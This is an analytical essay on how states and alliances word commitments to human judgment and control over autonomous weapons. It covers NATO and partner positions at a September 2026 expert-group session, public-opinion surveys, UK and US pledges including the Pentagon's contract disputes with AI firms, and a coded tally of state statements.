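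Those systems include the heavily computerized networks that carry information and orders. Requiring human control over all of them is a broader demand than requiring it over the decision to launch. The opponents may also have disliked the resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or objected to demands from states that have none. It is unclear from the vote which reason mattered most, but the vote does show that the United States can promise human control in one text and oppose it in another without contradiction. France similarly opposed this resolution and, less than a year later, called for human control over the use of force.

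A treaty could easily adapt the nuclear formula by requiring "human control over the decision to use an autonomous weapon". The United States might accept that without giving up much, since a commander could satisfy it by deciding to launch an anti-radar munition and then leaving it to search for two hours. Pakistan would presumably refuse, because the rule would not require anyone to be able to call off the attack during those two hours.

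## Alliances and shared vocabulary

Allies may use the same words because they expect to fight together. Suppose a Norwegian frigate and an American destroyer are protecting a convoy. The frigate's radar detects a missile first and sends the data to the destroyer, whose gun is set to automatic and fires before anyone can stop it. If a treaty requires Norway, but not the United States, to keep such weapons under a person's control while they operate, the destroyer has done something that Norway has promised never to do.

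Norway's legal risk depends on its part in the attack and on the wording of the treaty. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for helping another state only if the other state acted wrongfully. The treaty's duty would not bind the United States, so Norway could probably send the radar data lawfully. But if the treaty also forbade its parties to assist in such attacks, Norway would break it by sending the data. And if a Norwegian admiral commanded both ships and ordered the destroyer to switch its gun to automatic, Norway might be responsible for that order as its own conduct.

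When two navies escort a convoy together, both can satisfy a phrase such as "appropriate judgment", so their officers can write one set of rules of engagement. Shared weapons also give governments a reason to choose flexible wording, since a country that buys a missile without a radio link cannot easily add one to meet a stricter rule of its own.

However, allies can also solve the problem without agreeing on a word. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its parties to use these weapons or help anyone else use them. Norway, Belgium, Portugal and the United Kingdom joined it, and the United States stayed out. But Article 21 lets parties join military operations with states outside the convention that might use the weapons. If a treaty on autonomous weapons had a similar clause, Norway could insist on a strict duty of control and still sail with the American destroyer.

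NATO members already fight together under different rules. Norway and the United Kingdom based their arguments about the human role on Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, which binds neither the United States nor Turkey. On the last day of the September 2026 session, Turkey stated that it is not a party to the protocol and that its acceptance of the text did not make the provisions customary law, according to the United Nations transcript. The chair had amended several paragraphs before then to allow for such differences in national obligations.

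### What the shared texts ask for

NATO adopted its first strategy on artificial intelligence in October 2021 and revised it in July 2024, keeping its six principles of responsible use. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding list of practices that other states can endorse. The same year it submitted draft articles to the expert group with the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and Poland joined them in sponsoring a revised version. Three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have also taken place, in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

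| Text | What it asks of people | Who accepted it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles, 2021 | "appropriate levels of judgment and care"; "appropriate human-machine interaction" | All allies | Only allies could adopt it |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | A "responsible human chain of command and control"; training for "context-informed judgments" | Over 50 states, including most NATO members, Australia, Japan and South Korea | China, Russia, India |
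| Joint draft articles, 2023 | Ability to anticipate and control a weapon's effects as IHL requires | The six original sponsors and Poland | Most European allies |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Human oversight and responsibility | Over 50 states, including the United States and China | Israel; the hosts did not invite Russia |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | "appropriate human involvement", with measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force" | About 60 states, including the United States | China |
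| REAIM, A Coruña, 2026 | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command and control | 35 of 85 participants, including the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Canada and South Korea | United States, China |

American vocabulary influenced NATO. In its 2020 ethical principles for AI, the Pentagon told personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and NATO used the same words in its own principles a year later. Because NATO decides by consensus, Norway, Belgium and Portugal all agreed to them. But NATO's principles cover every military use of AI, including software that schedules aircraft repairs. A government can accept "judgment" for such software and still want "control" over weapons.

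In the Political Declaration, "control" has an older military meaning. A "chain of command and control" is a line of authority over people, from a general down to a gunner, and it exists whether or not anyone can stop the weapon after launch. Even this term is not standard among allies. In September 2026 Spain asked the expert group to write only "chain of command", arguing that there is a single chain and responsibility for control is part of it.

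The Seoul text uses "involvement", "judgment" and "control" in one sentence, and the United States endorsed it. At an online consultation in May 2025, US delegates opposed combining "judgment" and "control" in a single package. The change of president between the two events may explain the shift, but the texts also differ. The Seoul text mentions measures that relate to judgment and control, which is weaker than saying that the law requires both. It was also never meant to become a treaty, and a government can accept wording in a summit declaration that it would oppose in a draft legal instrument.

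At the A Coruña summit, several of the United States' closest partners endorsed a text that Washington declined to join, which fits poorly with the idea that allies follow its lead. Overall, the shared texts are better evidence that allies can agree on loose wording than that they use one vocabulary.

### The split inside NATO

In September 2026 the chair of the expert group proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". According to the United Nations transcripts of 1 September, the United States and the United Kingdom were the only NATO members to welcome the change outright. If fighting together produced a common vocabulary, NATO members should have reacted similarly.

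Norway was very sceptical and called the old phrase "already a major concession". Portugal wanted to return to that phrase because it thought the new order could suggest control without a human in the loop. Belgium would accept the reversal only as part of Ireland's stricter proposal, and only if the measures of control stayed mandatory.

Most of the others took intermediate positions. Germany, Spain, Italy, Greece, Bulgaria and Canada preferred the old order but could accept the new one. Several attached a condition, usually that the next sentence of the draft still say that human beings exercise the control. Finland accepted the chair's wording as a compromise, and France supported his paragraphs as written without commenting on the order.

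Interoperability does not explain this pattern. Norway's forces work closely with American and British forces, yet Norway was among the most reluctant to accept the reversal. Canada shares the air defence of North America with the United States and also preferred the old phrase. No ally mentioned joint operations as a reason for its choice in that day's debate. Governments may keep such reasons to themselves, but Portugal and France both stressed two days later that the text was not a treaty. A non-binding text cannot put one ally in breach when another fires, so the practical problem on the convoy would arise only if governments later put the words into a binding instrument.

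Many European allies also agree on wording through the European Union, to which 23 of NATO's 32 members belong. The EU took a demanding position, telling the expert group that human judgment and control must be retained during a weapon's "whole life cycle". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states had pressed for binding language to the same effect at the March session, and that delegations had disagreed sharply. EU membership could help explain why Germany, Italy and Spain preferred the phrase that the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, was glad to see changed. It doesn't explain Norway's position, since Norway has never been a member, and Denmark and Finland accepted the reversal despite being members.

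More European states sided with the United States on what the words require than on their order. The United States wanted the measures of control to be a list from which states could choose. Czechia, France, Finland, Turkey and Canada also denied, in different ways, that every state must apply every measure. Norway preferred not to say whether the measures were mandatory, and Belgium wanted them to be. An ally can defend the phrase "human judgment and control" and still share the American view of how much it should oblige armies to do, as Canada did.

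### Partners outside NATO

Australia, Japan, South Korea and Israel, all close partners of the United States outside NATO, supported the reversal. The first three have defence treaties with Washington, while Israel cooperates closely with it without one. Among NATO's European members, only the United Kingdom was as welcoming, so on this test the partners outside NATO were closer to the American position than the European allies were.

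Their reasons were less uniform. Israel disliked the old phrase because it suggested constant supervision. Australia was satisfied that the text presented control and judgment as a means of complying with IHL. South Korea mainly said that the change brought consensus closer. Even if Japan was following the United States, its reasoning was different. It supported the reversal while agreeing with the African Group that judgment comes before control, the argument Egypt used against the reversal. The same statement backed the British proposal on measures of control and agreed with France that people must decide case by case what compliance requires.

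These governments can also share a position while using different terms at home. Australia set out its national approach in a 2019 working paper on its "system of control" for weapons, a term that covers everything from design and training to rules of engagement. American delegates have been most wary of the word "control", but Australia interprets the word broadly enough for the two governments to agree on most of the substance.

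The debate over how to refer to international law produced a split that again resembled the one between the sponsors of the joint draft articles and most European allies. Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Korea and Israel supported the American phrase "applicable in armed conflict" or were ready to consider it, while Norway, Portugal and Finland preferred the chair's broader wording. But India and neutral Switzerland also liked the American phrase, which comes from the CCW preamble, and on 3 September the chair brought the draft into line with that preamble.

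Two days after the debate on word order, the partners reacted differently to the revised draft as a whole. South Korea was generally ready to accept the text, and its delegate said that the group was no longer almost there but "actually there", according to the United Nations transcript. Canada could accept the draft as presented, and Australia and Japan were broadly supportive. The American delegate praised the draft's balance but said that its statement of the law still needed work. If the partners had been acting as a bloc, they would more likely have withheld approval until the United States had what it wanted.

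There are some signs of coordination. Australia urged delegations to focus on changes "needed and capable of getting us to consensus". Japan said it was echoing Australia and South Korea, and used almost the same words. But in the same meeting, the American delegate adopted three tests that Switzerland had just proposed for judging the draft. Diplomats with only a day and a half left tend to repeat any wording that seems to be working, so such repetition is weak evidence of a common instruction.

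Looser partnerships with the United States don't seem to affect wording. The United States has designated Egypt, Pakistan, Brazil and New Zealand "major non-NATO allies", a status that eases arms purchases and military cooperation but doesn't commit it to defend them. All four preferred "human judgment and control". New Zealand, which also shares intelligence with the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia in the Five Eyes group, worried that reversing the order would put too much emphasis on supervision and too little on legal and operational decisions.

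Rivals can want the same changes. Russia and the United States both oppose new binding rules and consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Human Rights Watch lists both among the states that insisted on weakening the final text, which lost its references to ethical considerations and to the design and development of weapons. Russia had asked on 1 September for the draft to refer only to IHL, as Israel and Turkey did. Russia and the United States agree on these points without being allies, so similar wording from Canberra and Washington does not by itself show that their alliance produced it.

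### Shared threats

Australia, Japan, South Korea and Israel might support the same wording as the United States because they face dangers that call for fast, automatic weapons. North Korean missiles could reach Seoul within minutes, and Israel has had to intercept large salvos of rockets and missiles. Even without American pressure, governments facing such threats would have good reason to avoid a phrase that others could read as a demand for constant supervision.

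The theory works less well in Europe. Finland and Norway both border Russia and belong to NATO, but Finland found the chair's reversal balanced and wanted to shorten Ireland's stricter proposal, while Norway defended the old phrase and based its own proposal on Ireland's. The two had already split over the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Finland left it after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, as did Poland and the Baltic states, while Norway stayed in. The same threat can lead one government to seek more freedom for its army and another to put more weight on common rules.

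A country's distance from hostile states does not predict its choice of wording either. The United Kingdom and Australia do not border a hostile state, yet they supported the new phrase. Portugal and Spain do fit the theory, since they are far from Russia and preferred the old phrase.

The effects of threats and alliances are hard to separate in Asia, since Japan and South Korea are American allies largely because of the threats they face. A change in American policy would be a better test, because the threats would stay the same. One such change came in 2025, when the United States turned against the General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. No other NATO member voted against it, and neither did Australia, Japan or South Korea, so these allies did not follow Washington on whether to move towards negotiations. The revision of Directive 3000.09 that President Trump ordered could show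 whether they follow it on vocabulary. If the Pentagon drops "appropriate levels of human judgment" and its Asian allies soon stop defending judgment in Geneva, the alliance would be the more likely explanation.

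## Domestic audiences and public pledges

Governments also choose their words for people at home. Voters may fear "killer robots", legislators want to hold ministers to account, soldiers need to know what policy allows, and employees of technology firms may object to military work. A phrase about human control, judgment or involvement might reassure all of them. On this explanation, governments use the phrase mainly to signal their intentions, whatever it obliges the armed forces to do.

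A promise is a convincing signal only if breaking it would be costly. Political scientists use the term "audience costs" for the support that leaders lose when their own public sees them go back on their word. But the public has to notice. Suppose a government would lose ten points in the polls if voters learned that it had broken a promise about its weapons, and that it values the military benefit of breaking it at two points. It could promise that a person will approve every target, in which case a leaked manual might expose a breach. If the chance of that is 40%, the expected cost is

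0.4 × 10 = 4 points,

which is more than the benefit, so the government keeps its promise. If it promises only "appropriate" human judgment, hardly anyone can prove a breach. With a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost is

0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points,

and the promise does not restrain it. The vague promise is therefore cheaper, and it reassures just as well if voters don't notice the difference. Audiences that do notice should ask for definitions or enforceable terms.

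### What surveys show

The largest polls come from Ipsos, which ran them for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Ipsos, 2021) covers 20,505 adults questioned online in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021. On average, 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons, 21% supported it and 17% had no opinion. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (Ipsos, 2019) reports almost identical figures for a 2018 poll and 56% opposition in January 2017.

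The survey question, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021), described weapons that select and attack targets "without human intervention". It did not ask about a weapon that a commander confines to one valley for two hours. A minister who promises any human role can therefore claim to agree with the 61% who were opposed. The claim is easier to make because "control", "judgment" and "involvement" all seem to answer the opponents' most common objection. Two-thirds of them said that machines should not be allowed to kill, while 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% worried about technical failures (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

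Governments show little sign of adjusting their wording to public opinion, though the evidence is a few extreme cases from an old poll. In 2018, opposition to autonomous weapons was highest in Turkey, at 78%, with South Korea and Hungary at 74%. Governments facing such opposition might be expected to insist on "control", yet Turkey rejects human control as a freestanding legal rule, and South Korea welcomed the change to "control and human judgment". Israel fits this expectation better, since 41% of its respondents supported the weapons. Support was higher only in India, at 50%.

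Opinion also depends on the circumstances. *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) reports two survey experiments in which Americans were more supportive of autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, or if the weapons would protect American troops. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons, disputed his approach in Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). She doubted that his experiments measured the "public conscience" that the law of war refers to. Both may be right, because people can think a weapon is wrong and still want it when an enemy has one.

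In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons?*, Carpenter (2013) found that opposition to these weapons was higher among military personnel, veterans and their families than in the general public, and highest among active-duty troops. A pledge of human judgment may therefore matter for morale and recruitment as well as for votes.

Later experiments looked at other influences on opinion. Young and Carpenter's 2018 study, which they summarise in Good Authority, tested whether science fiction affects views on a ban. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines tended to be more opposed to autonomous weapons. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), the most recent of these studies, tested the influence of three worries about the weapons: accidents, responsibility for bad outcomes, and the indignity of being killed by a machine.

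None of these surveys compared "control", "judgment" and "involvement", so the claim that one of the words reassures voters better than the others is a guess. A researcher could test it by describing the same weapon to three random groups and changing only that word in the government's promise.

### How people misread the American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 shows that a vague phrase can reassure people because they hear a stricter promise in it. The directive requires appropriate human judgment, but it has never required a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Yet in February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said the army lacked the authority "to have a human out of the loop". Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that a person had to be part of any decision to use lethal force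 against another human, and that he thought this was well within current policy. Gregory Allen corrected both men in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), adding that the directive expressly exempted from senior review the counter-drone uses Pelini was responsible for.

Outsiders also misread the Pentagon's original directive. Human Rights Watch called it "the world's first moratorium" on lethal fully autonomous weapons, although it did not prohibit developing or using them. Lawfare argues that this mistake helped start the campaign for a ban, because some observers took the directive's ten-year lifespan, which is normal for Pentagon directives, to mean that the department was only postponing such weapons.

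Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive for 2023, did not want people to misunderstand it. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop perhaps the most pernicious myth about the policy, because it discourages the armed forces from developing weapons they are allowed to have. He describes a missile that uses AI to find an enemy aircraft after launch, with no way for anyone to overrule it. In his view, the commander who authorises the use of force and the operator who launches the missile have both exercised human judgment.

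His article counts against the idea that American officials chose "judgment" simply to calm the public, since he was publicly explaining how much the word allows. It also shows that vague wording may lead subordinates to obey a stricter rule than the one their superiors wrote, a drawback the simple calculation leaves out. But the Pentagon has repeated the myth itself, stating publicly that under the directive an operator has always been "in the loop".

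In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* said that a January Pentagon memorandum on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. That was probably wrong, since AP still quoted the requirement as current policy in June. Ordinary voters are unlikely to notice a breach if even an organisation that has followed the directive since 2012 cannot tell whether its central requirement still applies.

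### The British pledge in Parliament

In the UK, a House of Lords committee led by Lord Lisvane spent a year studying AI in weapons and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The report called on the government to ensure that "human control is consistently embedded at all stages of a system's lifecycle", as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024). The committee also said that the government must seek "public confidence and democratic endorsement" and give Parliament a larger role in decisions on autonomous weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

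It also recommended that the government adopt an operational definition of an autonomous weapon, according to UK Defence Journal's *Government cautioned over use of AI in warfare*. A definition would make the pledge politically harder to break. If ministers define such a weapon as one that selects and attacks targets after activation, a member of the Lords can ask how many the navy has and what its crews must do before using them. Without a definition, ministers can answer such questions by saying that the weapon in question is not autonomous.

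In its February 2024 reply, the government pointed to its existing commitment to "meaningful human control over weapon systems", according to Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI*. When the Lords debated the report that April, the defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said the government agreed with the advice to proceed with caution, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024).

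The reply used the campaigners' phrase, which is stronger than the "context-appropriate human involvement" that the ministry's 2022 policy requires. The government made the same promise abroad, telling the UN in 2022 that involvement must result in meaningful human control. However, Parliament cannot easily check the promise, because the government itself decides how much involvement is appropriate.

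### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the United States, the AI company Anthropic asked for a firmer commitment than a public pledge. The armed forces used its Claude AI models on classified networks. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of the models. Anthropic agreed, except for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. This account comes from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

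Anthropic's chief executive publicly refused to support fully autonomous weapons, which *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) defines as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He wrote that such weapons might prove critical for national defence, but objected that current AI systems were not reliable enough and that proper guardrails did not yet exist.

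The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had already said that the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* (2026). His position permits different weapons from Anthropic's, although the two sound almost the same. A munition that searches for radars and attacks them by itself seems to fall under Anthropic's exception because it selects and engages its own targets, but Parnell's promise could allow it because somebody has to launch it. Breaching a contract also gives the other party a right to sue, unlike breaking a promise made on social media.

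The Pentagon said it refused because no company should dictate how it makes operational decisions. Its refusal does not prove that it wanted weapons without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Anthropic denied seeking any say in military operations and said it had proposed contract language to rule that out. A government could reasonably object to asking a supplier for permission in the middle of a battle, whether the contract says "control" or "involvement".

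The officials cared about their domestic audience. In his memorandum recommending action against Anthropic, Michael complained that the company was using the talks for public relations and being hostile "through the press". On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk.

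OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" among the company's red lines. The contract language OpenAI published is narrower, prohibiting the system from directing autonomous weapons by itself if a law, a regulation or the Pentagon's own policy "requires human control".

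The choice of noun could matter here because the directive's general requirement is for human judgment. A Pentagon lawyer might argue that no policy "requires human control" over a particular autonomous weapon, so the restriction never applies. In *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, Howard and Versweyveld (2026) object more broadly that the clause adds no significant limit to "all lawful purposes", because the Pentagon can change its own policies. OpenAI says that the contract fixes today's standards, but Howard and Versweyveld cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court held that similar wording about applicable statutes meant the law as it later changed.

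Their argument is persuasive about the published clause, but OpenAI does not rely on the clause alone. It runs the models in the cloud rather than on the weapons, keeps its own safeguards in place, and has security-cleared staff monitoring the work. A drone whose link is jammed could not use a model in the cloud, although one with a working link might still receive targets from it. These arrangements let OpenAI see some of what the Pentagon does with its models, which voters cannot do.

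### Do such pledges constrain anyone?

A defender of the official phrases can reply that they lead to procedures that constrain armies even when no voter is watching. Horowitz points out that an autonomous weapon that could not comply with the law of armed conflict would fail its legal review. Under the 2012 directive, some weapons also needed senior review, in which the country's highest-ranking officer and two under secretaries had to certify that the weapon met 11 further requirements. By 2022 no part of the Defense Department had tried to get a weapon through senior review, and Allen took this as perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous the process was.

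The lack of applications may also partly reflect the misreading that Allen criticised, because an officer who wrongly believes that policy bans a weapon will not apply to build it. The procedures also have gaps, since the directive covers only the Pentagon and not, for instance, the CIA, and it lets officials waive the senior review. Human Rights Watch urged the department in 2023 to limit the waivers and make the reviews transparent. The public cannot tell from a secret review whether the government kept its promise, even if the review stops a bad weapon.

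Contracts can bind more tightly, which is probably why the two sides fought so hard over one clause. But a supplier has leverage only while the customer needs it. In August 2026 the California court ruled that one of the two designations of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation for its public statements. The following month a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority found that the designation was prompted by Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not by its advocacy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged that ruling. But the Pentagon has stopped using the company's products, a spokesperson told MeriTalk (*DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

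Parliamentary questions work more slowly and cannot stop a weapon, but they make ministers state exceptions that a slogan leaves out, as Lord Astor did in 2014 when he told Parliament about Phalanx. Critics can later compare each answer with what the armed forces do. An answer about who must authorise a ship's gun to fire is more useful for that comparison than another assurance of "meaningful human control".

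## What counts of state statements show

Researchers can find a quotation to fit almost any explanation of why governments choose their words. Content analysis is a way to guard against this. Researchers decide which documents to read and which categories to use, then sort, or "code", every statement by the same written rule. Ideally, a second person codes the same documents independently to show how far the result depends on one person's reading.

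### Surveys of many countries

Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) covers 97 countries that had set out their views in a multilateral forum since 2013. It draws on public statements and records which countries attended eight CCW meetings between 2014 and 2019. Thirty of the countries had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The vast majority regarded "human decision-making, control, or judgment" as critical to whether a weapon was acceptable and lawful.

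The second finding does not help compare the words, because countries that spoke of "judgment" and countries that spoke of "control" both count toward it. The list of 30 also groups countries with very different commitments. Bolivia is on it because of its only comment on the subject, in 2015, while Cuba had promoted a ban vigorously since 2014. China is on it too, although it wanted to ban only the use of these weapons, not their development or production. The survey's summary does not mention a check by a second coder.

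Stop Killer Robots' *Research and monitoring* describes the work of its monitoring team, Automated Decision Research, which dates from 2021. By April 2025 the team had counted 129 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument, 12 against and 54 undecided, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025).

The count of 129 uses a wider category than the count of 30, because a binding instrument can regulate weapons without banning them. The rise therefore does not mean that 99 governments changed their minds. Totals also depend on whether a researcher credits each member of a group with the group's statement. Human Rights Watch noted in 2020 that the Non-Aligned Movement, with about 125 members, had called for a binding instrument several times since 2018, but it did not add those members to its 30. A researcher who credited each member could have reported more than 100 supporters of an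 instrument that year. After the September 2026 session, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states, 70 of them CCW parties, in the narrower category of those in favour of moving to negotiations.

Both organisations campaign for a treaty, so they have a stake in how they interpret vague statements. That is a reason to want the doubtful cases listed, though it doesn't make their counts wrong.

Two other studies look at what states mean by human control. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), co-written with Harvard's human rights clinic, examines 30 written submissions and the discussion at the CCW meeting of September 2020. It finds that states that favoured new law often recommended prohibiting weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* finds that states agree on much of what "meaningful", "sufficient" or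 "appropriate" control or involvement requires, though they phrase it differently.

That second result fits the comparison of five weapons, in which most of the difference came from how strictly states read a word. However, a study designed to find common ground may give less weight to disagreements. The 2021 finding also covers only states that already wanted new law, which are the states most likely to agree with one another.

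Word counts are also difficult to make from summaries. Automated Decision Research condensed governments' submissions to the UN Secretary-General into short entries for Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of Submissions UNSG report on autonomous weapons* (2024). The overview warns that the entries cannot reflect each position's full nuance and may contain minor translation errors. They are a convenient guide to who wants a treaty, but anyone counting the words "control" and "judgment" would have to go back to the original submissions.

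### Close studies of a few states

Other studies examine a few powerful states in more depth. *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons* (Bode, Huelss and colleagues, 2023) compares the practices of China, Russia and the United States. *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (Qiao-Franco and Bode, 2023) finds "many shades of grey" in China's understanding of the human role, even though China has repeatedly supported a ban. *“Autonomous weapons” as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play* (Bächle and Bareis, 2022) analyses Chinese and American military policies and notes that it is often unclear which technologies people mean by "autonomous weapon systems".

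Close studies of two or three military powers can show what a count of phrases would miss. Mako writes in his Lieber Institute article that Chinese delegates insist on human control "time and again". A count would therefore put China among the firmest supporters of human control, despite its narrow test for prohibited weapons. But these studies cannot show how the other governments in Geneva choose their words.

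### A tally from 1 September 2026

The debate of 1 September 2026 allows a more direct count, because every delegation had the same change before it, from "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". The United Nations transcript of the morning and the United Nations transcript of the afternoon contain comments on these paragraphs from 48 states. (Five other participants also commented: the European Union, the ICRC, Human Rights Watch, Stop Killer Robots and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. The tally leaves them out.)

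The count places each state in one of four groups. A state supported the change if it welcomed the new phrase. It accepted the change if it said it could agree to the new phrase or consider it, even on conditions or after saying it preferred the old one. It preferred the original if it asked for the old phrase back or criticised the new order, without saying it could agree to the new phrase or consider it. General flexibility about the text does not count as acceptance. A state had no clear view if it did not address the order or did not mind which came first.

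| Position | States | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Supported the change | Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 6 |
| Accepted it | Belgium, Bulgaria, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Greece, India, Ireland, Italy, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, Peru, Spain | 18 |
| Preferred the original | Austria, Brazil, China, Cuba, Egypt, Pakistan, Portugal, South Africa, Sri Lanka | 9 |
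| No clear view on the order | Armenia, Bangladesh, Cameroon, Czechia, Ecuador, France, Mali, Nigeria, Russia, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, Turkey, Ukraine, United Arab Emirates | 15 |

Of the 33 states with a clear view, 24 supported the change or could accept it:

24 ÷ 33 ≈ 73%.

But 11 of the 18 that accepted it also said they preferred the earlier wording or had a problem with the new one. Together with the nine that preferred the original, they make up

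(9 + 11) ÷ 33 ≈ 61%.

Most of these states could work with the new phrase, but most also preferred the old one, so a delegate who quoted only one of the percentages could mislead people.

### The hard cases

Portugal said that it "could go along with the text as is" and then asked to return to the old phrase. The tally counts it as preferring the old phrase, since its flexibility concerned the paragraphs as a whole. India said it was comfortable with the new label, which is more positive than accepting it but less than welcoming it, and the tally counts this as accepting. China wanted "human control" at the core of the provision and backed the old phrase to show flexibility, so neither phrase was its first choice.

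Ireland's alternative paragraph complicates the coding because it used the new order but added stricter duties. Pakistan asked for the old order but also said it preferred Ireland's paragraph. Pakistan counts as preferring the old order because it liked Ireland's text for what it required of people. Panama and Colombia count as accepting the new order because they offered to support Ireland's text as a compromise on the wording.

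Some of the states without a clear view came close to expressing one. Sweden said it supported "human judgment and control", but it also welcomed the chair's suggestions and did not comment on the reversal. France could support the paragraphs as they stood and said nothing about the order. Finland accepted the chair's wording of the key paragraph as a compromise and did not discuss the order either, so another coder might reasonably treat France and Finland alike. Russia was ready to use whichever phrase the others chose. Ecuador cared about the substance "beyond the mere order of the concepts".

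The totals depend a good deal on such decisions. Of the 18 accepting states, Norway and New Zealand agreed only to "consider" the change, while Belgium, Colombia, Ireland, Mexico and Panama tied their acceptance to Ireland's text or a similar strengthening. A stricter rule would count these seven as preferring the original, raising its supporters from nine to 16. A looser rule could count general flexibility, or a favourable view of Ireland's text, as acceptance. That would move Austria, Brazil, Pakistan and Portugal out of the group preferring the original, leaving five.

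A check between coders would help, but it might not reveal this problem. Suppose one person codes by the rule in the table and another by the stricter rule. They agree on 41 of the 48 states, or about 85%. Some of that agreement could be luck, so researchers often use a measure called Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. If both coders assigned the four codes at random, each in the proportions they actually used, they would agree about 26% of the time. Kappa is then

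(0.85 − 0.26) ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 0.80.

Researchers usually regard this level of agreement as good, but all seven disagreements go in the same direction, so one coder would report nine states that preferred the original and the other would report 16. Nobody has independently repeated the coding in the table, and even a good score would not replace reading the coding rule and the hard cases.

### Who sided with whom

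Despite these problems, the tally shows some patterns. Twelve of the 30 countries that Human Rights Watch listed in 2020 as calling for a ban spoke in the debate. Six of them preferred the original, five accepted the change, and Ecuador had no clear view. None welcomed it. Among the other 36 speakers, only three preferred the original:

6 ÷ 12 = 50%, against 3 ÷ 36 ≈ 8%.

Whether a country had supported a ban by 2020 predicted fairly well whether it would defend the old phrase six years later. A few changes in the coding would not remove the difference. Under the stricter rule, which adds Colombia, Mexico and Panama to the first group and Belgium, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway to the second, the figures are still 75% and 19%.

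Of the six states that welcomed the change, all but Israel had sponsored draft articles together in 2023. Canada was the only original sponsor that did not welcome it.

These are associations, and the tally cannot show what caused them because several explanations would produce roughly the same grouping. Countries that called for a ban may defend the old phrase because they expect it to restrict weapons more. They may also have adopted one another's language after years of working together, or they may agree with the argument that judgment should come before control. The five sponsors could share a legal view, a set of military interests or a habit of drafting together.

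### Silence and group statements

At least 80 of the convention's 128 parties did not speak on these paragraphs that day. Some may have been content with either phrase, and others may have had no instructions or relied on a group to speak for them. Small delegations often cannot send an expert to every meeting. The silence of these parties therefore does not establish consent, and the 48 speakers may not be typical of the rest.

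Counting a group's statement as the position of each of its members would add many states but introduce errors. The European Union's statement used the original phrase without discussing the reversal. Fourteen of the EU's 27 members also spoke for themselves, and of these only Austria and Portugal count as preferring the original. Applying the EU's wording to every member would contradict what Denmark and Finland said and add 13 states that made no statement of their own.

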